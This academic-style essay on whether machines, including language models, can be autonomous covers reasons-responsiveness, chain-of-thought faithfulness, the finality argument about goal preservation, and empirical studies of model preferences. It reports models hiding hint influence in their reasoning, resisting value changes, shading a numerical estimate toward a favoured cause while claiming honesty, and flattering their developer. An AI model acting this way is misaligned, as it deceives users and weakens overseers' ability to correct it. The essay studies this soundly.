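Responsiveness to reasons isn't enough for guidance control, because somebody could secretly stimulate a person's brain so that she responded to reasons in the right pattern. The mechanism that produces her actions must also be her own. Fischer says she makes it her own by taking responsibility for acting from it, which involves having certain beliefs about her agency and its effects in the world. He adds that saying the right things doesn't count unless she has those beliefs. So a language model can't meet this condition just by writing that it takes responsibility.

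Battaglia (2026), in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, claims that machines can't properly satisfy either condition and that only persons who interact and communicate with one another can. She writes mainly about weapons, and wants to show that people must keep control of decisions to kill. She draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom making an assertion means taking on a commitment that one must defend if others challenge it. She also uses Stephen Darwall's view that moral obligations come from demands people make on each other as equals. She says AI systems produce outputs but don't take on commitments or answer challenges in this sense.

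Fischer does not mention communication in either condition. A sailor stranded alone on an island could still recognise reasons and hold the right beliefs about his own agency. Battaglia could reply that the sailor learned to do so among people who held him to account. But this describes how humans acquire the capacity, and she would need a further argument that nothing could acquire it in another way. She also argues from what giving and asking for reasons involves, and cites no tests of what machines do when someone challenges them.

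In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) similarly argues that language models don't own their outputs as commitments, aren't guided by reasons, and don't make choices by picking each word partly at random. He is right that randomness doesn't make a model self-governing. But he also relies on the fact that probabilities learned from data fully describe how a model works. On Fischer's account, an agent with a complete causal description may still respond to reasons, so this fact can't settle whether reasons guide a model.

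### Actions with two explanations

Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, define an autonomous action as behaviour that we can explain both by its physical causes, such as nerve cells or circuits, and by the agent's reasons. Only chemistry and biology explain a mosquito's bite, since nobody can reasonably suppose that the mosquito thought about it. A hiccup isn't an action for the same reason. Holding your breath to stop the hiccups is an action, because we can also explain it by your reasons, which are that hiccups are annoying and you have heard that this works. The reasons needn't be good, but they must be coherent enough to explain what you did.

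From this they argue to a surprising conclusion in four steps.

1. An action is autonomous if the agent's reasons for it can explain it.
2. The agent's reasons can explain it only if they are coherent.
3. Ethical principles are nothing more than necessary conditions for reasons to be coherent.
4. So an autonomous action can't be unethical, and a truly autonomous machine must be ethical.

The argument depends almost entirely on the third step, which Hooker and Kim defend by appeal to the universality of reason: if certain reasons justify my action, they justify it for anyone to whom they apply. From this they derive a generalisation principle, which requires that I can rationally believe my reasons are consistent with everyone who has them acting as I do. Someone who lies because it is convenient fails this test, because if everyone lied whenever it was convenient, nobody would believe the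 lies and lying would no longer achieve its purpose. The principle permits some lies. Office workers in Amsterdam told the Nazi police that they didn't know where Anne Frank's family was, in order not to give the family away. They would still achieve that purpose even if everyone with the same reason lied and the police stopped believing them.

They similarly derive a duty to respect other agents. If I override your plans for a reason, you could conceivably have the same reason to override mine, so I would be endorsing interference with my own plans.

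To meet these conditions, a machine must form what Hooker and Kim call action plans, which are rules of the form "if these reasons apply, do this". It must also test the plans, which requires beliefs about the world. An autonomous ambulance, for example, would have to work out that drivers would start to ignore sirens if every ambulance used them merely to save time. The machine must also state its true reason in full generality. Otherwise a designer could write a separate rule for each route and hour, such as using the siren for routine trips from one hospital to another between nine and ten. Each rule would pass the test because following it would hardly affect other drivers, even though the real reason in every case is to save time.

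Hooker and Kim say that the output of a robot's neural network is a cause of its behaviour, not a reason for it. To be autonomous, the robot must therefore also generate reasons for the actions its network selects.

### From coherent reasons to ethical ones

A swindler wants money and has noticed that people believe him, and these reasons seem enough to explain his lies. Hooker and Kim accept that a driver can have a coherent reason for avoiding a safe bridge if an earlier accident there makes him nervous. It is hard to see why the swindler's reasons explain less. His plan would fail in a world where everyone lied for convenience, but an explanation of what he did has to fit the world he actually lives in.

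Hooker and Kim would reply that by deciding to lie, the swindler has decided that everyone with his reasons should lie, and so has contradicted himself. But accepting that a reason applies to others isn't the same as deciding that they should act on it. A chess player who takes her opponent's queen knows that he would have equally good reason to take hers, but she hasn't decided that he should, and she will try to stop him. The swindler can admit that others have as much reason to swindle as he has, and still hope that they don't.

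The tests may also fail to rule out some wrong actions. Hooker and Kim mention a caregiver robot that microwaves its owner's cat to make dinner. Respect for the owner's plans would presumably rule that out, but the tests might permit cooking a stray. If every robot with the same reason cooked strays, they could still make dinner, and on Hooker and Kim's account a cat probably has no action plans to interfere with. In an earlier paper of the same title, Hooker (2018) argues that anyone who values happiness for its own sake must value everybody's happiness, but this would not apply to a robot that valued only finished dinners.

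Other accounts of autonomy don't lead to Hooker and Kim's conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that a person can govern herself without being able to tell right from wrong. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some theorists accept any values the agent has adopted on her own, while others require that she be able to correct her values by objective standards. Even the stricter theorists require only this ability, which a person can have without using it.

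Their view also has a serious drawback. If no unethical behaviour is action, a thief does nothing when he steals, in the sense in which you do something when you hold your breath. Hooker accepts that agents may not be responsible for their actions on his theory, and thinks ethics is better off without the notion of responsibility. The argument also would not make anybody safer by itself, because a machine that planned brilliantly, explained itself fluently and lied whenever it was useful would still be lying to people, even though it would not count as autonomous. Hooker and Kim admit that they offer a concept and not an engineering solution.

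We can reject the third step and keep the first. It remains plausible that a machine acts for reasons only if its reasons explain what it does, and people can investigate whether they do.

### Whether written reasoning shows a model's reasons

Hooker describes a household robot that hasn't washed the dishes. When asked why, it says its joints are beginning to rust and its mechanic advised it to keep away from water. Hooker thinks that if he can routinely talk to the robot this way, he can rationally regard it as an agent. But the reply explains the dirty dishes only if the rust really kept the robot from the sink. If its battery was flat and it made up the story afterwards, the rust wasn't why it left the dishes unwashed.

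Language models make this testable because many write out a chain of thought before they answer. Researchers call the chain of thought faithful if it reflects how the model reached the answer.

In one common experiment, researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a misleading hint in the prompt. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) both found that models frequently follow the hint without mentioning it. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes a similar effect, in which reordering the options in a multiple-choice question influenced the answers but was not mentioned in the stated reasons.

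The score in such an experiment is the proportion of answers changed by the hint for which the model's reasoning mentions the hint. If a hint changes a model's answer to 30 questions out of 100, and the reasoning mentions the hint in 12 of those 30, the score is 40%. The other 70 questions don't count, because there was no influence to report. The score also depends on who or what judges whether the reasoning mentions the hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) is about how sensitive such evaluations are to the choice of classifier.

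Other tests interfere with the reasoning itself. Suppose a model works out that a flower bed of 20 square metres, at 5 litres per square metre, needs 100 litres. The researchers change the 5 in its reasoning to a 6. If the model now answers 120, it was using what it had written. If it still answers 100, it got the answer some other way. Researchers can also make the model answer before it has reasoned, or replace the reasoning with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, the model didn't need the reasoning. Lanham and colleagues introduced several of these tests in 2023, but later papers disagree about what that study found. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* reports that larger models were generally more faithful, while *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites the same study as evidence of unfaithfulness, especially in larger models. The study is therefore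 not a safe basis for predicting that the problem will disappear, or get worse, as models grow.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) separates three conditions that reasoning should meet and that these experiments can confuse. Reasoning is sufficient if it determines the answer, complete if it includes everything in the prompt that affected the answer, and necessary if the model uses it instead of going straight from the prompt to the answer. If a model uses a hint without mentioning it, its reasoning is incomplete. Reasoning fails the necessity condition if the model ignores an altered number in it, however sensible the reasoning looks.

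According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Emmons and colleagues and Sydney Von Arx found in 2025 that a model's reasoning does tend to be faithful when the model needs it to succeed. A model that has to multiply two long numbers step by step can't easily ignore the steps. But Boppana and colleagues reported in 2026 that a model often goes on reasoning long after it has settled on its answer, and they call this continued reasoning performative. Levy and colleagues argue that we should see the chain of thought as a stored state of the computation rather than a message. A bookkeeper's column of figures likewise determines her total but doesn't show why she decided to check that account.

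Some researchers try to avoid the problem by design. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a method in which the model translates a question into program code, which is then run, so the answer is certain to come from the code. This works for sums and logic puzzles, but nobody can translate "should I water the lawn?" into code without first deciding which reasons matter.

### Changing what one does and saying why

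A machine can have the ability to change its conduct when its reasons change, or the ability to say truthfully why it acted, without having both. Suppose a model switches its answer to B after a hint says that a botanist favours B. The botanist's opinion is often a good reason to change one's mind, so the model has responded to a reason, but if its written reasoning mentions only leaf shapes, its account is false. A smoke detector with a recorded voice that announces "smoke in the kitchen" gives a true account whenever it sounds, but only smoke will ever change what it does.

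Unfaithful reasoning therefore counts differently against a machine depending on the account of autonomy. Fischer and Ravizza ask what the agent would recognise and do, so a false report isn't in itself a failure. A juror may acquit a man because she likes his face, yet sincerely cite his alibi. Her report is wrong, but the verdict should worry us because his face influenced it. Similarly, a model that drops a correct answer because of a misleading hint shows that some of the considerations that move it are poor ones.

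The machine's report matters much more for Hooker and Kim. They require the machine to give the reasons for its action, and a story that had no part in producing the action can't explain it. Frankfurt's and Dworkin's accounts face a related difficulty, because an agent can hardly endorse or reject a motive that never comes up when it reflects. A model whose reasoning leaves out the hint therefore hasn't endorsed following it. Its internal activity may still represent the hint, but that would be evidence that the hint influenced the model, not that the model reflected on it.

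*Position* (2026) describes a test of whether a model acts on the reasons it states. The researchers identify the factors the model gave as decisive, alter them in the prompt, and check whether its behaviour changes as its reasoning implied. For example, if a model advises against watering because rain is forecast, they remove the rain from the forecast and ask again. The test would not detect an additional influence that the model left out of its reasoning, so it works best alongside the experiments with hints.

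*Position* also proposes training models to pass the test. A model could learn to pass either by acting on the reasons it gives or by reporting whatever already causes its behavior. Both would make its explanations more reliable, but only the first would give its stated reasons more control over its behavior. A developer who trained for both at once might not know which she had achieved.

The same method would help with the locked tap. Suppose the garden robot leaves the lawn dry and says the drought was the reason. Its owner could tell it that the drought bulletin was about another county, and change nothing else. If the robot still doesn't water the lawn, something other than the drought was probably stopping it.

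## Testing whether the machine's ends are its own

A garden robot that stops watering when it learns of a drought may have responded to a reason. But a drought is a reason to stop only for an agent that wants to save water, and somebody may have given the robot that aim. A more demanding idea of autonomy concerns whether the robot's aims are its own.

### Giving oneself the law

Kant described autonomy as the capacity to "give oneself the law". In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) interprets this as deciding for oneself what goal or principle to act on, as when an agent decides to devote itself to knowledge or justice. He calls this full autonomy. An agent with a predetermined goal that can never change lacks it, however well the agent copes on its own.

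Kant's idea of autonomy is narrower than picking a purpose, because the law a person gives herself must be one she could will everyone to follow. She can't make cruelty her law just by deciding to. Hooker and Kim's generalisation principle comes from this part of Kant, but most people in the debate about machines leave it out and require only that an agent set its own ends.

In a handbook chapter called *Autonomy*, the philosopher Michael Wheeler asks what a machine would need in order to have self-generated goals that diverge from ours. He starts with three conditions from Boden, each of which a machine can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

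- The machine's own experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct its behaviour, so two machines of the same make may respond differently to the same thing.
- Those mechanisms organised themselves and were not imposed by a designer. In Craig Reynolds's computer simulation of a flock, each bird only keeps a suitable distance from its neighbours and matches their speed, yet the flock as a whole steers around obstacles.
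- The machine can reflect on these mechanisms and selectively change them.

Wheeler thinks these conditions are not enough, and that a fully autonomous agent must also be able to arrive at its own life-plan and modify it in light of experience and evidence. He leaves open whether planning a life requires consciousness and what makes a life-plan the agent's own. He expects that answering the second question will require a theory of the self.

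Wheeler then turns to an easier question, whether a machine could adopt new pro-attitudes (states that favour an outcome, such as desires and values). Niker, Reiner and Felsen argue that the human brain does this by Bayesian inference, which updates the probability of a hypothesis when new evidence comes in. Engineers have long used the same method, so Wheeler thinks a machine might be able to adopt new pro-attitudes too.

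Suppose the garden robot thinks its owner is equally likely to want a green lawn or not to care. She then leaves the sprinkler off for a dry week. The robot takes the probability of her doing this to be 0.2 if she wants a green lawn and 0.8 if she doesn't care. The probability that she wants one falls from 0.5 to (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8), or 0.2, and the robot becomes less inclined to water. But this happens only because the robot wants whatever its owner wants, and the dry week is no evidence against that goal. Bayesian inference can revise a desire that depends on a belief, but it is harder to see how it could revise a final goal, one the agent pursues for its own sake.

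### The finality argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and Steve Omohundro, who write about the long-term risks of AI, argue that a rational agent would never revise its final goal. Totschnig calls their four-step reasoning the finality argument.

1. A rational agent has a well-defined final goal, because without one it would do nothing or act arbitrarily.
2. It judges every option by how well the option serves that goal.
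3. Replacing the goal would make the agent less likely to achieve it.
4. So a rational agent will not replace its final goal.

A garden robot whose final goal is moist flower beds might consider adopting the goal of saving water instead. It might predict that the beds would be moist on 80 days this summer if it kept its present goal and on 30 if it switched. After switching, it would be satisfied with the water it had saved, but it has to decide while its goal is still moist beds, so it would keep that goal. A second version of the argument is that only a higher goal could justify replacing a final goal, and by definition no goal is higher than a final one.

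Bostrom imagines a superintelligent machine with the final goal of making paper clips, which turns the whole universe into paper clips because it never reconsiders. Proponents of the argument fear this outcome, but the argument also gives them hope, because a machine with the goal of serving humanity would not reconsider its goal either.

Step 3 has exceptions. Suppose the water company can read robots' programs and cuts off water to any robot whose goal is to keep beds moist. Our robot might then keep more beds moist by giving up that goal. This would hardly be a free choice of ends, though, since the robot would be choosing its new goal to serve the old one. The argument also covers only changes that the agent makes deliberately, and not, for example, an engineer replacing the robot's goal.

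### Totschnig's reply

Totschnig objects that the argument treats an agent's final goal as entirely separate from its understanding of the world. Bostrom makes this separation explicit when he says nearly any level of intelligence could go with nearly any final goal. Today's machines seem to support this view, since engineers could program a self-driving car to knock over stop signs instead of carrying passengers. But Totschnig thinks a general intelligence, which develops an understanding of the whole world including itself, would be different.

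Totschnig begins his reply by arguing that an agent has to understand its goal in terms of its own concepts, which change as it learns. He takes an example from Steve Petersen, who asks whether an object still counts as a paper clip once the machine has used up all the paper and all the people who could clip it. If the machine decides that the object doesn't count, it has no reason to turn the universe into such objects.

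Totschnig argues that specifying a paper clip's alloy, shape and size, but not its purpose, would not rule this out, because technical terms depend on other terms and ultimately on scientific theories. The metre, for example, is defined by how far light travels in a vacuum in a fraction of a second. If the theory behind such terms turned out to be wrong, the machine would have to reinterpret its goal or give it up as meaningless.

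The second part of the reply concerns whether the goal is valid. Totschnig thinks a general intelligence would understand what goals are, and would therefore know that a goal has authority only if it furthers some value. It would adopt only goals that seemed valid by the values it recognised. Philosophers disagree about whether values come from the objective world, reason, evolution or an individual's own will. On each view, he expects the machine to change its original goal once it finds values in that source.

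### A goal about phlogiston

Totschnig mentions in passing that a goal that referred to phlogiston would puzzle us. Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that phlogiston was a substance given off by burning things, and that a candle in a sealed jar goes out when the air can absorb no more of it. Suppose they had built a machine to ventilate a workshop, with the final goal of keeping as little phlogiston in the air as possible, and it opened the windows whenever the lamps burned low.

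The machine then learns that metal heated in a sealed vessel gets heavier while the air gets lighter by the same amount. Like Antoine Lavoisier, it concludes that burning takes oxygen out of the air and that phlogiston doesn't exist. It could now interpret its goal in at least three ways.

| Interpretation of the goal | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| Keep the amount of phlogiston low, taken literally | Nothing, because the amount is always zero |
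| Supply what the chemists called air without phlogiston, which was in fact oxygen | Pumps in pure oxygen, so that one spark could burn the workshop down |
| Do what the chemists wanted, which was to keep the air fit for people to breathe | Opens the windows as before |

According to the finality argument, the machine should judge these options by its present final goal. But if the goal is to supply oxygen, pumping in oxygen is best, and if the goal is to provide breathable air, opening the windows is best. Taken literally, the goal is achieved whatever the machine does. The machine can't use its present goal to choose among these interpretations, because it first has to decide what that goal is.

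The finality argument therefore doesn't cover this case. In a passage that Totschnig quotes, Bostrom foresaw that an AI might go through "ontological crises" and discover that its earlier thinking about values was confused. He still hoped for a final value that stays essentially the same while the machine comes to understand it better. The chemists would get what they hoped for only if the machine could reach the third interpretation.

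### Whether reinterpreting a goal is choosing one

Totschnig argues that an agent that reinterprets its goal in effect sets that goal for itself. His main reason is that nobody can predict how a learning machine will come to understand the world. But unpredictability is a poor test of self-government, because the share-buying program that breaks ties at random is also unpredictable and does not govern itself.

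How the machine arrives at its interpretation matters more. If its builders had given it a rule to read every instruction according to its author's purpose, it would be like a clerk who learns that a firm has moved and sends her manager's letter to the new address. She has changed what she does, but she is still carrying out the manager's plan. The machine would have a better claim to have chosen its goal if it asked which interpretation was worth pursuing and rejected pure oxygen because a fire could kill people. But it must then have already cared about people, and that concern would have decided its choice.

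The same difficulty affects Totschnig's argument about validity. If a machine rejects its goal because of values it recognises, those values rank above the goal, and a defender of the finality argument can say they were the real final goal all along. Totschnig could answer that the machine may discover values by coming to understand the world, without relying on earlier ones. The dispute then depends on whether understanding alone can give an agent something new to care about, which philosophers have debated for centuries.

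A machine might also know that people expect goals to have a justification without requiring one for its own goals. An anthropologist can learn why a community fasts without gaining a reason to fast herself. Totschnig's argument works only if the machine demands a justification for its own goals, and its general knowledge doesn't guarantee that it will.

He concludes that both the fear of a paper clip machine and the hope of controlling a superhuman machine are unfounded. This is too strong, because his argument only gives us reason to think that a machine's goal may change. The new goal might be just as harmful, or the machine might do great damage before it reconsiders.

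### Whether anyone chooses a first goal

If an autonomous agent had to choose all its ends, it would need some standard for choosing the first one. Either it already had that standard without having chosen it, or it had none and chose arbitrarily. This problem has the same form as Ryle's regress of volitions. It applies to people as much as to machines, since nobody decides as a baby to prefer company to loneliness.

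Adults sometimes reorient their lives. Totschnig describes someone who has given all her efforts to a political cause and then leaves it to devote herself to her family. Defenders of the finality argument reply that she never had a final goal. In their view, evolution and society have left people with a jumble of competing drives, and a different drive has now become dominant in her. Totschnig admits that this is probably true of some people, but he thinks others change direction because they have changed their minds about what is valuable.

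It would be hard to tell these explanations apart in a given person. The first seems right if she left politics because she was exhausted, while the second is more plausible if she had concluded that the cause was harming the people it was supposed to help. Even then, she probably judged the cause by her long-standing concern for those people. Most people seem to govern themselves this way, revising some of their ends in light of others that they leave in place for the time being.

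Requiring a machine to choose its ends from nothing would therefore be unfair. Wheeler's requirement that an agent be able to modify its plan in light of experience is more reasonable. The reply about human drives also limits the finality argument, because that argument applies only to agents with a single well-defined final goal. If people govern themselves without one, a machine might too. Whether a particular machine has such a goal is partly an empirical question.

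### Preferences in language models

Totschnig wrote in 2020 that existing machines couldn't outgrow their goals because they understood only a limited domain, such as road traffic. Language models have learned something about almost every subject, and no engineer writes a ranking of outcomes into them. Researchers have therefore tried to infer the models' preferences from their choices.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500. One outcome was receiving a pet parrot, and another was AIs gaining the legal right to own property. From each model's choices, the researchers estimated a utility for every outcome, a number for how strongly the model favours it. Because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, they gave each utility an average, μ, and a spread, σ. The probability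 that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0, and both have a spread of 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time.

Utilities predicted the models' choices better as the models got larger. No set of utilities would have predicted haphazard choices well. Circular preferences, such as favouring x over y, y over z and z over x, fell below 1% in the largest models. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60% of the time.

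Developers surely did not intend some of these preferences. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems have emerged in language models. They also found that larger models had more similar values, and suspect this is because developers train them on much the same text.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, reply that fitting utilities to a fixed set of choices is too easy a test. If a model prefers a week's holiday to a new bicycle, it should normally also prefer a better holiday to the bicycle. They took 100 statements, mostly from the same set, and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most worth choosing. They compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A model passed a comparison if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

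Across 16 model configurations, the average pass rate was only 59.5%. Yet when asked to compare two versions of the same statement directly, the models preferred the better one about 97% of the time. Larger models were not reliably more consistent. With reasoning switched on, for example, GPT-5.4 Mini passed 74.3% of comparisons and the larger GPT-5.4 passed 58.6%.

This test is strict because one small dip among seven versions of a statement counts as a failure, even though most of the models' choices showed a clear upward trend. It is also lenient because a model passes if its choices don't change at all as the statement improves. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, 80.1%, and its choices were notably flat on average. The contradictions are real, but the pass rates are a rough guide to each model's coherence.

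### How far the preferences depend on the question

A preference that changes every time the question is reworded is unlikely to be an end of the model's own. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) distinguished rewording a question from changing the task in which it comes up. They had five models make choices either with no stated task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

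They tested rewording on one model, which ranked countries by traits such as beauty and life expectancy. Rewording made a significant difference in 10% of comparisons, and changing the task did so in 37%. In a separate experiment with 50 outcomes like those of Mazeika and colleagues, the broad order hardly changed from task to task, with an average correlation of 0.96. But 60.8% of the outcomes significantly changed rank between at least two tasks. The rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another also varied. For the median pair, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest.

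The researchers didn't establish whether the task changed the models' preferences or only their predictions of what the user expected. A speechwriter who works for two politicians will defend different priorities for each. We don't infer that she has no values, but we can find out what she favours when she isn't writing for anyone. The choices that models made without a stated task don't similarly show what they favour, because those choices often differed more than average from their other choices.

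Mazeika and colleagues had models evaluate futures in which their own preferences were reversed. Larger models were more opposed to large reversals, as the finality argument predicts. But the models were only comparing descriptions, and the researchers say their results don't indicate active resistance to being changed. Trhlik and colleagues also found that the strength of such a preference can depend on the task. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. This was true for two regions when it was writing a video script, and for none in the other tasks.

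### Whether the preferences move the model

An agent that has an end normally works toward it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether seven models would work harder for outcomes they favoured. They first estimated each model's utilities, which correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write competition entries, which were essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won.

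Other models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake. Entries written for a favoured outcome won 51.2% of the time against entries written for a disfavoured one, which is no better than chance. The models were capable of better work, since their entries won 76.8% of the time when the researchers simply urged them to try hard. They did write worse entries when the outcome was plainly harmful, but Zhou and Ackerman had picked causes that developers had probably trained models to oppose.

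Other experiments suggest that models' values do affect what they do, even against the user's wishes. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentioned a bet that would send money to a good or a bad cause depending on the answer. In one run, the good cause would get the money if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and kept lowering its figure until it reached 36 million, while insisting that it was being honest. In an exploratory experiment, models also put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

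These findings are compatible with Zhou and Ackerman's. A broad moral preference may affect a model's behaviour even if a slight preference for saving one species over another does not. The clearest effects, however, involve values that developers at least partly intended. Claude models also gave more favourable forecasts when a user was thinking of investing in Anthropic, their developer. Betley and colleagues note that Anthropic's written guidance for Claude covers both moral values and how Claude should relate to the company. There is weaker evidence that unintended preferences, such as GPT-4o's ranking of nationalities, influence what models do outside the choice test.

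Asking a model what it wants won't settle whether its ends are its own. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' answers about their own behaviour fitted other models nearly as well. Other models' self-descriptions even predicted a given model's behaviour better than its own did. The paper concludes that models have a theory of how AI behaves in general, but not of themselves.

Even if a model acted on a stable preference that nobody intended, it wouldn't follow that the model had set that end for itself. A dog may be terrified of thunder although no breeder wanted it to be, but the dog didn't choose its fear.

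Evidence that a model sets its own ends would have to come from how it revises its preferences. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to share the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and report that this reduced its political bias even in new scenarios. But they chose the assembly and did the training. They also say that GPT-4o may deny valuing one country's people above another's when asked outright. Suppose a researcher showed such a model that its choices weighed those lives ten to one, and it rejected the ratio as unfair. If it then valued the lives equally in later conversations, without being reminded and across different kinds of writing, it would have used one of its ends, fairness, to correct another.

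## Testing whether being designed rules autonomy out

Even if a language model used its concern for fairness to correct another of its ends, someone could object that people had trained it to care about fairness, so the correction was their doing too. This objection concerns where the model's preferences came from, so it applies however well the model reasons and however stable those preferences are. People were already making it a century before anyone built an electronic computer.

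### Lovelace, Turing and Samuel on originating

In the 1840s, Ada Lovelace wrote notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose calculating machine that Charles Babbage designed but never built. To guard against exaggerated ideas of its powers, she wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. People had to supply the procedure, but they did not need to know the results in advance. They could give the engine a formula nobody had worked out, as long as they knew which operations to use, and she thought the engine might determine things that human brains could hardly work out without error.

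*Lady Lovelace and the Autonomy of Machines* (2013), a blog post, presents Lovelace's remark as an argument that machines are not autonomous because they can do only what we order them to do, and so everything they do derives entirely from human orders. According to the post, the argument isn't about minds. Lovelace could admit that sufficiently clever engineers might build a machine that understands language, and still say that it understands only because they arranged for it to. The post rejects this argument and traces it to the belief that artefacts depend by nature on their makers.

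The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) answered several versions of the objection. One was that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing asked who could be certain that their own original work was not just the growth of a seed planted by teaching. Another was that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, usually because he had been careless in working out what they would do. He thought his critics assumed that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it.

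The reply about surprise is the weaker of the two. Turing mentions a small program that answered any sixteen-figure number with another number, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict the next one. But he had written the program himself, so its unpredictability was no sign that it had originated anything. The reply about teaching is better because it applies the critics' standard to people. Hardly anyone has ever had an idea of their own if ideas that grew out of other people's teaching don't count.

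Turing also described a kind of machine that casts doubt on the first premise. He suggested writing a program that imitates a child's mind rather than an adult's, then educating it, partly with signals of reward and punishment. A reward would make the machine more likely to repeat whatever it had just done, and a punishment less likely. Its teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside it. Turing found it strange to say that such a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do, since its teacher would not know what orders to give.

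The dispute resumed ten years later in the journal *Science*. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, rejected the claim that only what people have put into a machine can come out of it. Arthur Samuel, who had written a checkers program that learned from practice, defended the claim a few months later. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel*, a page of quotations, reproduces his statement that the intentions a machine seems to have are either its programmer's or subsidiary ones derived from those by rules the programmer specified.

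An intention can derive from someone's instructions without being that person's intention. Suppose an owner tells her garden robot to keep the roses alive, and when the tap runs dry the robot starts draining the neighbour's fish pond. The robot's aim came from her, but she never intended to drain the pond and may be horrified. Samuel's claim fits trained models even less well. GPT-4o weights American and Japanese lives unequally, but nobody at OpenAI specified a rule from which it derived that weighting.

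Samuel thought that anyone who disagreed with him must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* raises a third possibility in its reply to Lovelace's objection. If people are free although they are deterministic physical systems, computers might be free too. To resist this argument, a follower of Samuel has to find a difference between how people and machines acquire their intentions.

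### Ann and Beth

Hakli and Mäkelä, two philosophers at the University of Helsinki, propose such a difference in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016). They note that critics of machine agency usually pick a capacity, argue that moral responsibility requires it and then deny that robots have it. Engineers reply that they will build it into the next generation. To avoid this exchange, Hakli and Mäkelä suppose that a robot is conscious, has emotions, reflects critically on its values and adopts the ones that reasons best support. They argue that it may still lack autonomy, and therefore responsibility, because of how it acquired these capacities and values.

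The philosopher Alfred Mele gives an example in his book *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Her equally talented colleague Beth values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has examined over many years. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. When he fails to persuade her, he secretly hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and then brainwashers who give Beth the same hierarchy of values and remove everything that competes with it. Beth now works as hard as Ann and loves it. If the two women reflect critically on their own priorities, they reach the same conclusions.

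Mele says that Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't. If he is right, autonomy depends partly on an agent's history, because the two women don't differ in any relevant way now. The example challenges Frankfurt's account, on which a desire is the agent's own if she endorses it, because Beth wholeheartedly endorses her love of work.

Mele explains the difference by asking whether the agent could get rid of the attitude. A pro-attitude is practically unsheddable if the agent's psychology prevents her from deliberately creating conditions in which she could eradicate or greatly weaken it. Such an attitude is compelled, and she holds it authentically only if she arranged the compulsion herself. This exception would cover a gambler who pays a hypnotist to make him permanently unable to enjoy betting, because he chose to have this unsheddable distaste.

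Unlike Beth, a robot had no earlier values for an engineer to wipe out. Mele considers a similar case, in which a devil creates an agent with some unsheddable pro-attitudes, along with the agent's approval of them and reasons for approving. The devil hasn't bypassed the agent's control over its mental life, because there was no agent until that moment. Mele still thinks it reasonable to regard these attitudes as compelled, and he calls them innate. He would extend this view to an agent that already exists but has no relevant control over its mental life when somebody engineers its attitudes.

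### The attitude a robot needs to do anything

Hakli and Mäkelä think robots are in the position of the devil's creature. Their argument runs as follows.

1. A robot without any pro-attitude would do nothing, and would not even try to learn.
2. Its makers must therefore program at least one, such as a reward function, which gives a score that the robot tries to maximise.
3. The robot cannot shed this attitude.
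4. The robot did not arrange to have it, so the attitude is compelled and not authentic.
5. Whatever the robot does because of this attitude is therefore not autonomous, and the robot is not responsible for it.

Hakli and Mäkelä accept that a robot can learn and behave in ways its designers never foresaw, but they don't think this makes it autonomous, because its programmed attitude guides the learning. For contrast, they describe the son of a tyrannical soldier who absorbs his father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years he grows uncomfortable with the killing, goes through a crisis, gives up nearly everything he believed in and becomes a peace activist. They doubt that a robot could shed what its makers programmed the way people can shed even values drilled into them as children.

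In 2016, Hakli and Mäkelä presented this argument as support for the common intuition that robots aren't moral agents, but did not claim to have settled the matter. Their later article, *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), makes the firmer claim that robots, as products of engineering, cannot be autonomous in the sense that responsibility requires. If so, they add, a robot can't take even a share of the responsibility when it works in a team with people.

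### Drives that nobody chose

One reply is that people didn't choose their first drives either, and these drives seem to meet Mele's definition of innate compelled attitudes. A baby feels hunger before she has any control over her mental life, and she will never be able to get rid of that drive.

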